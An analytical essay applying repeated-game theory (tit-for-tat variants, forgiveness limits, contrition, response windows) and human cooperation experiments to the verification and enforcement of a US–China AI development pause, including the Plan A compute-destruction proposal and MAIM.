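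Tit-for-two-tats almost never responds to an innocent state. If errors are independent, a compliant state sets off alarms in two successive quarters about once in 105 years. But a rival can advance every second quarter without ever provoking a response. The rival then gets 2.85 a quarter, while the state playing tit-for-two-tats gets 1.55. Noise makes this only slightly riskier for the rival, since a false alarm may fall next to a true one.

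*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) traces the moves round by round and shows that win-stay lose-shift corrects mistakes of every kind. The strategy is odd for a security agreement, though, because a state that followed it would go back to pausing immediately after a quarter in which its rival had openly raced. Against a rival that never stops, the state would pause every other quarter and average 0.8, less than it would get by racing throughout. It would also keep advancing for as long as the other side failed to object, so a state that strayed by accident would have no reason of its own to stop.

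When both states hear the same alarm, win-stay lose-shift is the same as the one-quarter suspension, which was slightly too short to deter cheating. Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, "Prudent Pavlov", which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. This is the same as the two-quarter suspension, which does deter cheating. They note that rules of this type evolved and did very well in Kristian Lindgren's simulations, where strategies mutated and competed over many generations.

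### How much a state can forgive

Generosity has a limit, because a rival that expects forgiveness will cheat. Let q be the share of apparent breaches that a state lets pass, and suppose for now that it sees every breach. A rival that advances for one quarter and then goes back to pausing gains T − C = 0.7. With probability 1 − q it meets retaliation in the next quarter and gets S instead of C, a loss of 1.9. Cheating once is therefore unprofitable if

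q ≤ 1 − (T − C)/(C − S) = 1 − 0.7/1.9 = 63%.

A rival might also cheat all the time. It would get 3.2 in quarters when the other state forgives it and 1.0 in the rest, so its average exceeds 2.5 only if q is above (C − R)/(T − R) = 1.5/2.2 = 68%. The limit on q is the lower of the two figures. With the usual textbook payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the lower figure is one third, the share that generous tit-for-tat forgives in Boerlijst and colleagues. They credit the rule to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

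Forgiving this often prevents most of the damage from monitoring errors. If monitors err 5% of the time in either direction, two states that forgive 63% of apparent breaches have an average long-run payoff of 2.47, compared with 1.825 under strict tit-for-tat. With this much forgiveness, a false alarm leads to an average of 0.6 quarters of retaliation, counting both sides.

The largest share of alarms that a state can safely forgive falls quickly once monitors start to miss breaches, because a missed breach goes unpunished just as a forgiven one does. If monitors catch a breach with probability d and raise a false alarm with probability f, and the state forgives a share q of alarms, then cheating raises the chance of retaliation by only (d − f)(1 − q). At a discount factor of 0.95, the largest safe value of q is 1 − 0.39/(d − f).

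| Breaches detected | False alarms | Alarms that a state can forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 61% |
| 90% | 5% | 54% |
| 75% | 5% | 45% |
| 60% | 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 5% | 14% |
| 44% or less | 5% | None |

So the figure of 63% badly overstates how lenient a state could be under the monitoring assumed earlier. With 50% detection, it could forgive only about one alarm in seven, even though about five in six are false in that example. A government that looked only at the evidence would want to forgive most alarms, but if it did, its rival would begin to cheat. A longer response would allow more forgiveness. The state could forgive 56% of alarms if it responded to each of the others with two quarters of one-sided development, with the suspect pausing throughout.

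Molander writes that generosity need not expose a player to the risk of exploitation. This is true in that the exploiter gains nothing, but the victim can still be hurt. A rival that cheats constantly against a state that forgives 63% of breaches gets 2.39, a little less than it would get by complying. The forgiving state gets 0.75, less than the 1.0 it could have had by racing. A government that is sure its rival will calculate correctly can accept this. If the rival's leaders might overrate their chances, or if its laboratories might escape their control, the government needs a way to withdraw its generosity after repeated alarms.

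Boerlijst and colleagues prove that a player can choose its responses so that the opponent earns the same long-run average whatever it does. With Gan's payoffs, a state could hold its rival's average to exactly 2.5 by always pausing after the rival paused, forgiving 63% of lone breaches, and returning to the pause with a probability of 79% after a quarter in which both raced. The rival would then gain nothing by complying rather than cheating. Drafters would want to stay well below the limit, so that compliance is clearly the better choice.

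### Contrition and the need for a shared record

Contrite tit-for-tat needs no such fine-tuning. Each player is in good or bad standing. Defecting without provocation puts a player in bad standing, and cooperating restores it to good standing. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing without losing its own. Suppose a company in B exceeds the training limit, and B's government finds out. B is in bad standing, so A advances for one quarter while B pauses, and then both return to the pause. B does not retaliate, because it knows that its own violation justified A's advance.

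A government would also have good reason to follow contrite tit-for-tat, unlike plain tit-for-tat. Under plain tit-for-tat, B has to answer A's wrongful retaliation, which starts a feud worth 1.9 a quarter, when B could get 2.5 by letting the matter drop. Under the contrite rule, A gains from its quarter of licensed development, and B accepts the loss because refusing would leave it in bad standing and bring another quarter of the same loss. Boerlijst and colleagues checked each possible situation and found that, when players sometimes make mistakes, no other strategy can do better against contrite tit-for-tat than contrite tit-for-tat itself.

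They also simulated competition among strategies for a million steps or more, with new strategies appearing at random and poor performers dying out. One set of runs used payoffs of 3.5, 3, 1 and 0, which make the temptation to defect fairly weak, as in Gan's game. Of 100 runs that began with a population of pure defectors, 71 settled on contrite tit-for-tat or a close variant, and 20 on win-stay lose-shift or a close variant. The other nine got stuck on a rule under which players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

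Every error in those simulations was a mistake in carrying out a move, and the player who made it could recognise it. In a false alarm, A misreads B's pause, puts B in bad standing and advances. B believes its own standing is good, so A's advance seems to it an unprovoked breach, and it puts A in bad standing and advances in turn. A sees a second offence, and the feud proceeds exactly as under plain tit-for-tat. Contrition fails because the two sides disagree about who is in good standing, and neither believes it has anything to be contrite about. A state whose laboratory broke the limit without its government's knowledge is in the same position as B, even though the alarm is true.

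A shared record would solve the problem. A joint inspectorate would publish every alarm, and both governments would agree in advance that an alarm puts the suspect in bad standing, whether or not it cheated. An innocent suspect would then sit out one quarter without retaliating, just as a guilty one would, and the pause would resume. With 5% false alarms and 50% detection, the pause is worth 2.44 to each side, and a cheater expects to lose 0.81 for a gain of 0.7. This is the one-sided response from the discussion of penalties, and it rewards accusations in the same way. But it shows that the contrite rule can work even when a suspect does not consider itself guilty, as long as it accepts a procedure that will sometimes find it guilty by mistake.

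### Returning less than the same act

Reciprocity and proportionality are easily confused. Tit-for-tat is reciprocal because if one state appears to have developed AI for a quarter, the other does the same for a quarter. A proportionate response might be much smaller if the evidence is weak or the breach minor. The difference does not appear in the two-move game, where states can only pause or advance, but real states could develop AI at any speed in between.

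Suppose that each state answers an apparent breach with one half as large, and that payoffs scale with the size of the advance. If state A wrongly concluded that state B was running a full-speed training programme, A would resume development at half speed for three months. B would respond at a quarter of full speed, A at an eighth, and so on. The responses would total no more than three months of full-speed development, and after four rounds they would be too small to matter. If each response were instead as large as the one before, the total would grow without limit.

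As long as payoffs scale in this way, a half-size response deters as well as a full-size response that comes half the time, so the same limits on forgiveness apply. If monitors detect every breach, a state can shrink its response to 39% of the apparent breach. If they detect only half, the response must be at least 86%. Scaling down every response is easier to defend to a legislature than ignoring one alarm and punishing the next. It also lets a government adjust the size of its response to the strength of the evidence, which random forgiveness does not.

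Drafters would need to measure the size of a response by progress rather than by computing power. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. A state that resumed development with half of its usual research computing power would therefore move at 71% of full speed, and it would have to use a quarter to move at half speed. This relationship is an assumption, and two rivals might well disagree about it. Each would tend to see its own response as small and the other's as large. If each in effect responds more strongly than the other did, the responses grow instead of dying out.

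### How people play when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle noise. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs for small sums of money. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's chosen move with a probability of 1/8. A player who cooperated gave up two points, and the partner gained between three and eight, depending on the treatment.

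When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. At higher ratios, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. Gan's payoffs fall between those of the two treatments most favourable to cooperation, judging by how much mutual cooperation is worth compared with the temptation to defect.

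The effect of noise is clearest at a ratio of four, the only one that the researchers ran with three different error rates.

| Error rate | Cooperative moves | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became much more lenient when they knew that a defection might be a mistake, and many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, but doubling it did. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were more lenient and forgiving at the lower error rate, and did not settle on an explanation.

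They then estimated which of 20 strategies best described each treatment. With an error rate of 1/8 and a ratio of four, about 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats and 7% used tit-for-tat. Others waited for three defections, or waited for two and then punished twice. Nobody appeared to use win-stay lose-shift, even though it was an equilibrium in this treatment. The researchers had guessed that people would find it counterintuitive to cooperate right after mutual defection.

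Tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a game against the mix of strategies that people played, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 25.4 for win-stay lose-shift, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Lenient rules did best, but tit-for-tat was only about 2% behind because games were short and many partners were forgiving. The severe rules earned far less. In theory, players can exploit tit-for-two-tats, but hardly anyone did. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than playing it from the start.

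According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016. But the errors in the experiment were easier to deal with than errors where one partner sees a move that never happened. The computer told players when it had changed their own move, and both partners saw the same final moves. A player whose move was changed was like a government that discovers an unintended breach on its own side.

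In an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), which Fudenberg and colleagues summarise, players never saw their partner's move. Both saw only a noisy signal, like a shared alarm, that looked the same whichever of them had defected, so they could not play tit-for-tat. Players mostly used trigger strategies based on the latest signal, so they were less patient with ambiguous evidence than the Harvard players were with visible defections.

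In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity also helps because it communicates trust, which unintended uncooperative behaviour would otherwise wear down. This can work only if the other side knows that someone has been generous. If a government suspects cheating because of a secret report and quietly does nothing, its rival has no way of knowing that it has been forgiven. To communicate trust, the government would have to say that it had received a report of possible cheating and had chosen not to respond.

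### Applying this to a pause

Two governments would have less chance to learn than the players in these studies. In the simulations, bad rules died out over a million steps. The Harvard players each had about ten partners, and even in the last third of the session 23% of those in the main high-benefit treatment still defected constantly, although this earned the least of the common strategies. A state that defects from the start never finds out that its rival would have cooperated. The two sides in a pause would have one partner each, perhaps twenty quarters, and no practice games. This favours a rule that they can write down and explain to each other over one that works only after long adjustment.

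They would also start from unequal positions, so the effect of the same act would depend on which side did it. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that diffuse from the leader. If the leader develops alone for a quarter, some of what it learns reaches the follower, but if the follower develops alone, it narrows the gap and the leader gains nothing. The follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, but only 4.4 months if it had the same computing power as the leader. A leader could not safely wait for a second alarm before responding to a rival with equal computing power, but it might be able to with a weaker one.

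The most serious difference, as with suspensions, is that racing cannot be undone, and its harm depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months, and the second half takes about three months and accounts for three quarters of the cumulative danger. Three months of retaliation late in the process could therefore advance AI as far as 15 months at the beginning. If the two states took turns retaliating, AI development would still continue at half the speed of a full race.

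Forgiveness then becomes more valuable, because a mistaken retaliation does more harm, but also riskier, because a cheater gains more from a quarter of secret cheating. With perfect detection, strict tit-for-tat deters cheating until the value of a quarter of unilateral cheating rises from 3.2 to 4.3. With 50% detection, it fails at 3.31, so almost any increase is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

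Much of this difficulty comes from requiring the response to be the same act as the breach. In the calculations, the response only has to lower the suspect's payoff by about 1.9, whatever form it takes. An intrusive inspection, a withheld shipment of chips or a temporary cut in the suspect's computing quota could in principle do this without either side training a more capable model. It is hard to say whether any of them would hurt a government that much, since 1.9 on Gan's scale is the difference between a mutual pause and pausing while a rival pulls ahead.

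## When there is little time to answer a secret advance

Temporary suspension and tit-for-tat both assume that a state that falls behind in one quarter can respond in the next. That may not be true with AI, because a secret advance could go unanswered until it yields a decisive lead (a breakout). The response window is the time in which the other side can still respond.

The case for a full response to the first alarm rests on three premises. A lead in AI may be decisive, because a state with much better systems could disable its rival's defences or permanently outgrow the rival's economy. The lead may come quickly, because AI speeds up AI research. And punishment after a breakout is useless, because a government that has already won has little to fear from a rival that resumes training. If all three are true, a government that waits for better evidence risks losing everything, which is far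 worse than ending the pause by mistake.

Arms control negotiators faced a version of this problem. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit of it, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. A 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal used a similar test, whether remedies could reverse the damage in time. Both standards require a timely response, but not necessarily at the first sign of a violation.

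### Whether a lead would be decisive and how soon it could come

A temporary lead is decisive only if the cheater can use it before the other side recovers. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts a secret programme on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models after 12 months. The leader still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first, in month 39.6, even if it does nothing until the pause ends on schedule. This is because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. But the follower is ahead for two years before the leader restarts. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what the follower could do with it, for example in cyberattacks, which the simulation does not cover.

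Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a more extreme case, in which a state might gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a short time. Their report, *Part III*, is about AI chips with built-in hardware that can prove or restrict how the chips are used. If verification worked almost in real time, the state would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they do not find particularly plausible. This offers little reassurance about a pause whose monitors need months to detect a violation.

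The evidence on speed is mixed. Gan's six-month lag is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). But a secret programme would probably have far less computing power than a national AI industry. In their summary of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects. This is reassuring if the declared projects keep developing, but in a full pause they stand still, so even a slow secret programme can catch up.

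Gan's follower is rather like a covert project, since its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. A state that diverted a large declared data centre would catch up much sooner.

### How long the window stays open

Gan's model accepts that punishment after a breakout is worthless, and asks whether a pause can survive anyway. The follower gains ground in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month, and knowledge that spreads from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap G. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

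T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/*a*) months.

As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and closing the rest depends on its own slow research. A six-month lag can therefore take 12 months to close.

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both sides keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even though the pause forbids using it to train better models. A secret programme that starts later can therefore use more computing power. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap between the two countries does not change.

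The two governments then choose how much monitoring to buy. Let m be the average number of findings a month against a state that is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. Monitors find a cheater in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other side then restarts and the cheater gets R = 1.0. If they find it too late or never, it gets T = 3.2. (The payoffs here describe final outcomes again, as Gan intended, and not single quarters.) Cheating doesn't pay if

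e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R,

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. This is the deterrence condition. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032, so monitors would take 31 months on average to find a cheater. That is much longer than the window, but it still gives them the 32% chance of finding it in time that makes cheating no better than complying.

Monitoring must also cost each state no more than the state gains from a pause compared with a race, which is the participation condition. Gan sets this cost at 27m, and the gain is C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. The two conditions together require a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures.

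| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to find a cheater (months) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

The third column shows the slowest monitoring that still deters cheating. The states can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, when its payoff falls to the 1.0 that each could get by racing. At month 24 monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither state would pay for it. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, Plan A raises a related worry that the longer a permanent pause lasts, the greater the risk that someone secretly succeeds.

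Month 18.9 depends on an invented monitoring cost, so it is not a forecast. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be supported through month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, no pause could begin. The date also assumes that the leader can restart at once. A one-month delay moves the date up to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it up to month 10.9. Gan fixes the window for answering a secret advance by the leader at 12 months. If that window instead shrinks as computing power grows, and the progress made by a 12-month full-speed programme is decisive, the date becomes month 12.4.

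So deterrence is possible even if nobody can punish a breakout afterwards, but it depends on a potential cheater calculating correctly. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the two states would need six times as much monitoring, and each would give up 5.2 for a pause that gains them 1.5. The most monitoring they would accept at the start catches a cheater soon enough in only 49% of cases.

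The window also limits how long a government can investigate. If monitors find a secret programme four months after it began and restarting takes one month, a 12-month window leaves seven months to investigate. After two years of the pause, the window is shorter and the same delays leave about three weeks. A waiting period that is safe early in the pause could be far too long later.

### What false findings do to the example

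These figures leave out false findings, which Gan acknowledges could make cooperation harder. If compliant states face a 1% chance of a false finding each month, a 36-month pause has a 30% chance of at least one. If each state has its own monitors with that error rate, the chance is 52%.

In a rough extension of Gan's game, any finding ends the pause for good, and the chance of a false finding is 1% a month for the pause as a whole. Two compliant states then have only a 70% chance of keeping the pause for all 36 months, which lowers their expected gain over racing from 1.5 to 1.04. Cheating becomes relatively more attractive, and the states have less to spend on preventing it. Deterring cheating at the start of the pause would take 0.052 findings a month, but the states would pay for only 0.039. The pause could begin only if the false-finding rate fell below about 0.6% a month.

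A finding of cheating would not prove much, either. At Gan's minimum, monitors report a cheater in about 3% of months. If they also wrongly report a compliant state in 1% of months, a finding roughly triples the odds that the state is cheating, so an official who had put the chance at 2% would raise it to about 6%. Monitoring that is good enough to deter a government can therefore still be much too weak to justify a restart.

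In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors considers the deal breaking down a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project. If that is right, a rule that restarts development at the first finding guards against a covert project but adds to the larger risk that the deal breaks down.

### When restarting beats waiting

Suppose that a government has to decide now whether to restart or wait until the outcome is settled, and let p be the probability that the other state is cheating. If the other state is cheating, restarting gets the government R instead of S, so waiting would cost it R − S. If the other state is innocent, restarting costs C − R. Restarting is therefore better when p(R − S) is greater than (1 − p)(C − R), or

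p > (C − R)/(C − S).

With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 1.5/1.9 = 79%. It is this high because S (0.6) is not much lower than R (1.0). In Gan's model, a state that waits while its rival breaks out loses control over AI but keeps everything else it values, unless there is a catastrophe. Leaders who thought a breakout would end their country's independence would set S far lower. The threshold falls to 20% if S is −5 and to 12% if S is −10.

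The next table applies these thresholds to the alarms in the earlier example, where one, two and three independent alarms raised the probability of cheating from 2% to 17%, 67% and 95%.

| Value of S | Threshold | Independent alarms, 2% prior | Shared error, 2% prior | Independent alarms, 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | Restart after three | Not after three | Restart after two |
| −5 | 20% | Restart after two | Restart after two (barely) | Restart after one |
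| −10 | 12% | Restart after one | Restart after one | Restart after one |

The two lower rows change S but leave R alone, which is hard to justify because a state can also lose a race. This weakens their apparent support for a hair trigger when leaders are frightened enough of a breakout. Gan's figure for R is the same whether two racing states split control of AI or each has an even chance of winning all of it. Suppose each has an even chance. For S to be −5, subordination to the rival must be worth −6, and since half of the races that avoid catastrophe end in subordination, R falls from 1.0 to −1.1. The threshold then rises from 20% to 48%. For S = −10 it is 44%, and however bad subordination is, the threshold never falls below 37.5%.

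On this reading, a single alarm that raises the probability to 17% is never enough to justify restarting, though two independent alarms would be for these leaders. An official who started at 10% would still restart after one. The lower values of S are also extreme when compared with a catastrophe, which in Gan's payoffs destroys everything of value and counts as zero before costs. A leader who puts subordination at −6 considers it much worse than a catastrophe.

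A government can often gather more evidence before it decides, which favours waiting even with S at −10 and R at 1.0. Suppose it has had one alarm and could take three months to run a second, independent check, which detects half of all cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent states. It restarts only if the second check also indicates cheating. Even if every cheater the check misses goes on to break out, checking first is better as long as the chance of a breakout during those three months is below 27%.

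Whether a government should check an alarm before restarting depends on the window for answering a secret advance. If monitors have a 50% chance of raising an alarm in each quarter of cheating, some first alarms will come early enough for an immediate restart to work but too late for a three-month check first. These make up 14% of the alarms that come in time for an immediate restart when the window is 12 months, and 33% when it is 8.61 months. The same government should therefore check first if the alarm comes at the start of the pause, but restart immediately if it comes a year later. If the check took one month instead of three, the government could keep checking first until later in the pause.

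### Whether the threat to restart is credible

Restarting means joining the race that the pause was meant to prevent, so a government that fears the race may not restart. Under Gan's Proposition 3, restarting is worthwhile if the control that a state recovers, multiplied by its chance of surviving to enjoy it, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to everything else it values. In the example, the first quantity is 1.2 and the second is 0.8. If nothing else changes, the threat to restart stops being credible once the probability of catastrophe in a race rises from 40% to more than 53%.

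The takeoff simulation behind Gan's paper gives a much higher figure: an 80% probability of catastrophe for a full-speed race from the start of the pause, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. At those odds the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. By then the window for responding is already shrinking, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the states gain so little from pausing that they would pay for enough monitoring only through month 0.1.

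For the first six months of the more dangerous scenario, only a cheater's own fear of what it was building could hold it back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines how far such fear can deter racing. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but gives the system it builds a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model expresses the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

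Each state has two thresholds for the cost of catastrophe. Above the lower one, it pauses if the other side pauses, and above the higher one, it pauses even if the other side races. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. Between those values, neither state wants to cheat on a mutual pause, and each would restart if the other cheated. Above 8.9, the threat to restart is no longer credible, but equal states don't need it because neither would cheat.

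A state that is ahead may be unwilling to respond when the other side cheats. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. By racing alone, the follower can raise its own chance from 12% to 38%, and it remains tempted until the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.6 in the model's units. The leader is unwilling to race in response once the harm exceeds 1.4. Between those values the follower cheats and the leader lets it, an outcome they call "Subversion". A larger lead makes this worse, because the leader then has less to lose by staying paused. The model has no monitoring or later rounds, so applying it to a pause already under way is an inference, but it suggests that the United States could have trouble making a threat to restart believable because it was far ahead.

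### Ways to lengthen the window

A government with more time can ask for better evidence before it acts, and one way to get more time is to stop development earlier. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Nobody knows which capability level is the dangerous one, so it is better to stop early. Stopping early also lengthens breakout time, because a state that cheats from a lower level has further to go.

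The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set limits on enrichment that were meant to keep breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, at a year or more. The drafters of an AI pause could likewise decide how many months they need to detect, check and answer a violation, and then stop development at a capability level that leaves at least that much time. The table gives rough estimates, based on Gan's equations, of how many months a secret programme would need to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, depending on where development stopped and how much of the leader's computing power the programme had.

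| Where the pause stops development | All of the leader's computing power | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that automates machine-learning engineering | 18 | 33 | 51 |
| A quarter of the way from there to surpassing human scientists | 7.0 | 16 | 31 |
| Halfway | 2.9 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.1 |

These figures assume that the programme starts as soon as the pause does and that its computing power doubles every six months, which a hidden project might not manage. They also depend on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as fast over this range. But the pattern should hold wherever AI strongly accelerates AI research. Unlike uranium enrichment, AI progress is very hard to forecast, so drafters who needed a year to respond would be wise to aim for two or three. To gain that time, both countries would have to give up useful systems. They may also have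 to withdraw existing models, though they cannot recall those that anyone can already download.

Less computing power also lengthens the window. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. In Gan's model, a hundredfold cut in computing power slows research only tenfold, but limiting its growth matters a great deal. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last date at which cooperation is supportable would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing.

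Better security at the leader's laboratories might delay the follower more than limits on its chips would. Gan finds that halving the rate at which knowledge spreads adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Tighter security conflicts with Plan A, which would make research transparent so that each side can see what the other is doing. This transparency helps monitors find a secret programme, but it also gives the programme knowledge it can use.

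A shorter window can also be enough if both states agree to do the same safety research during the pause and verify it, because the pause becomes safer and each has more to lose by cheating. In Gan's example, the shortest workable window then falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and cooperation can be sustained through month 25.5. This requires the extra inspections to be cheap.

Aarne and Petrie focus on the size of the cheater's head start. They set the value of a stable agreement at 1 and assume that after a defection both sides race. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Defecting first is then unprofitable if

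(value of winning) × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × (defector's chance of winning) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves little room for a head start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Accounting for this would make defection somewhat more tempting.

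Chips could enforce the limits themselves by refusing forbidden training runs, or they could only report what people use them for. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, provided that it controls the risks as long as both sides comply, except in a world where even a brief violation could be decisive. If chips enforced the limits, a state that secretly found a way around them could train freely while its rival's chips were still locked, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. If the chips only report, either side can break the agreement easily, but the other can respond as soon as it finds out, so the defector's chance of winning stays closer to 50%.

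A government that can restart quickly also has less reason to restart early. It can use the time to find out what happened, and some of the same hardware could help. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run, a state that had lost track of some could show that it was denying them licences, whether or not it had lost them honestly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a small violation, the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. They think an agreement can recover from such a violation if the offender has not gained too large an advantage, though the discovery of one secret data centre would raise the question of how many others there are.

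## Threatening to destroy both sides' computing power

A government that fears an AI race has little reason to respond to cheating by starting one, and its rival may know this. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China that relies on a different threat. If the deal breaks down, both countries lose nearly all the computing power they have built since signing it, so that neither can race quickly. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

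Plan A is only partly a pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move slowly towards superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Software progress stops in about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, so models then improve mainly by getting bigger, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The two countries halt in the mid-2030s and use their existing systems for safety research, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains.

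### How the threat works

Each country would build its new data centres within easy reach of the other, with the American ones in Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States could do the same to China's data centres if China broke the deal.

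One of the plan's authors defends placing each side's sites near its rival as a way to avoid a war. The United States could not hold a site in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the chips as it left, so China would gain nothing by seizing them. If the sites were farther from the rival, their owner might try to defend them, or the rival might decide that an attack was not worth it. In either case, the chips could survive the end of the deal.

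Both countries would then fall back on protected reserves, which the plan calls "cold storage". These match what each party had before the deal: 80% of the total for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Forethought's growth figures imply that the world would have about 10,000 times as much computing power in 2040 as in 2030, so by 2040 the reserves would be tiny compared with what the two sides stood to lose.

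Like grim trigger, MACD has only two settings, but grim trigger ends in a race, while MACD is supposed to leave neither side able to race. If each state gets D after the destruction, a state gains nothing by cheating when the chance of a timely response is at least (T − C)/(T − D). With Gan's payoffs, the required chance is the same 32% as before if D equals the 1.0 that each state gets from racing. It falls to 22% if the destruction is so damaging that D is 0.

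But a state that could get 1.0 by racing would not choose to get 0 by destroying everyone's chips. It would carry out the threat only if it preferred the aftermath to a race. If it valued the aftermath at 1.5, for example, the threat would be credible, but deterring defection would require a 41% chance of a timely response. A worse aftermath makes the threat a stronger deterrent if it is believed, but also makes it harder to believe.

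### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a looser version of this deterrence in March 2025. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, such as by covertly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data centre. The three argue that the AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Those who want governments to encourage this dynamic recommend a clear ladder of escalation that rivals know about in advance. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi treats MACD as a version of MAIM.

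MAIM needs no treaty and allows a small response. A false alarm might set an innocent state's training back a few weeks, whereas under MACD it could lead to the destruction of most of the world's computing power. But covert sabotage is a poor way to send a message. Engineers whose training run fails may just look for a bug. If they find the sabotage, an innocent government will think its rival has attacked without cause, and it may hit back. Strikes on data centres would be a use of force, which the law of countermeasures does not allow. MACD avoids some of this confusion because each state agrees in advance to let the other destroy its chips, but it gives up the option of a smaller response.

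### Computing power that builds up during the pause

Forethought's main objection is that Plan A makes its own breakdown more dangerous. The fear behind the plan is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 100 times as much as in 2033. Forethought compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder, because an explosion would be much faster if one ever started.

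The next table shows how long an explosion would take if it would have lasted a year in 2030. The last column uses Gan's milder assumption that 100 times as much computing power makes research ten times as fast.

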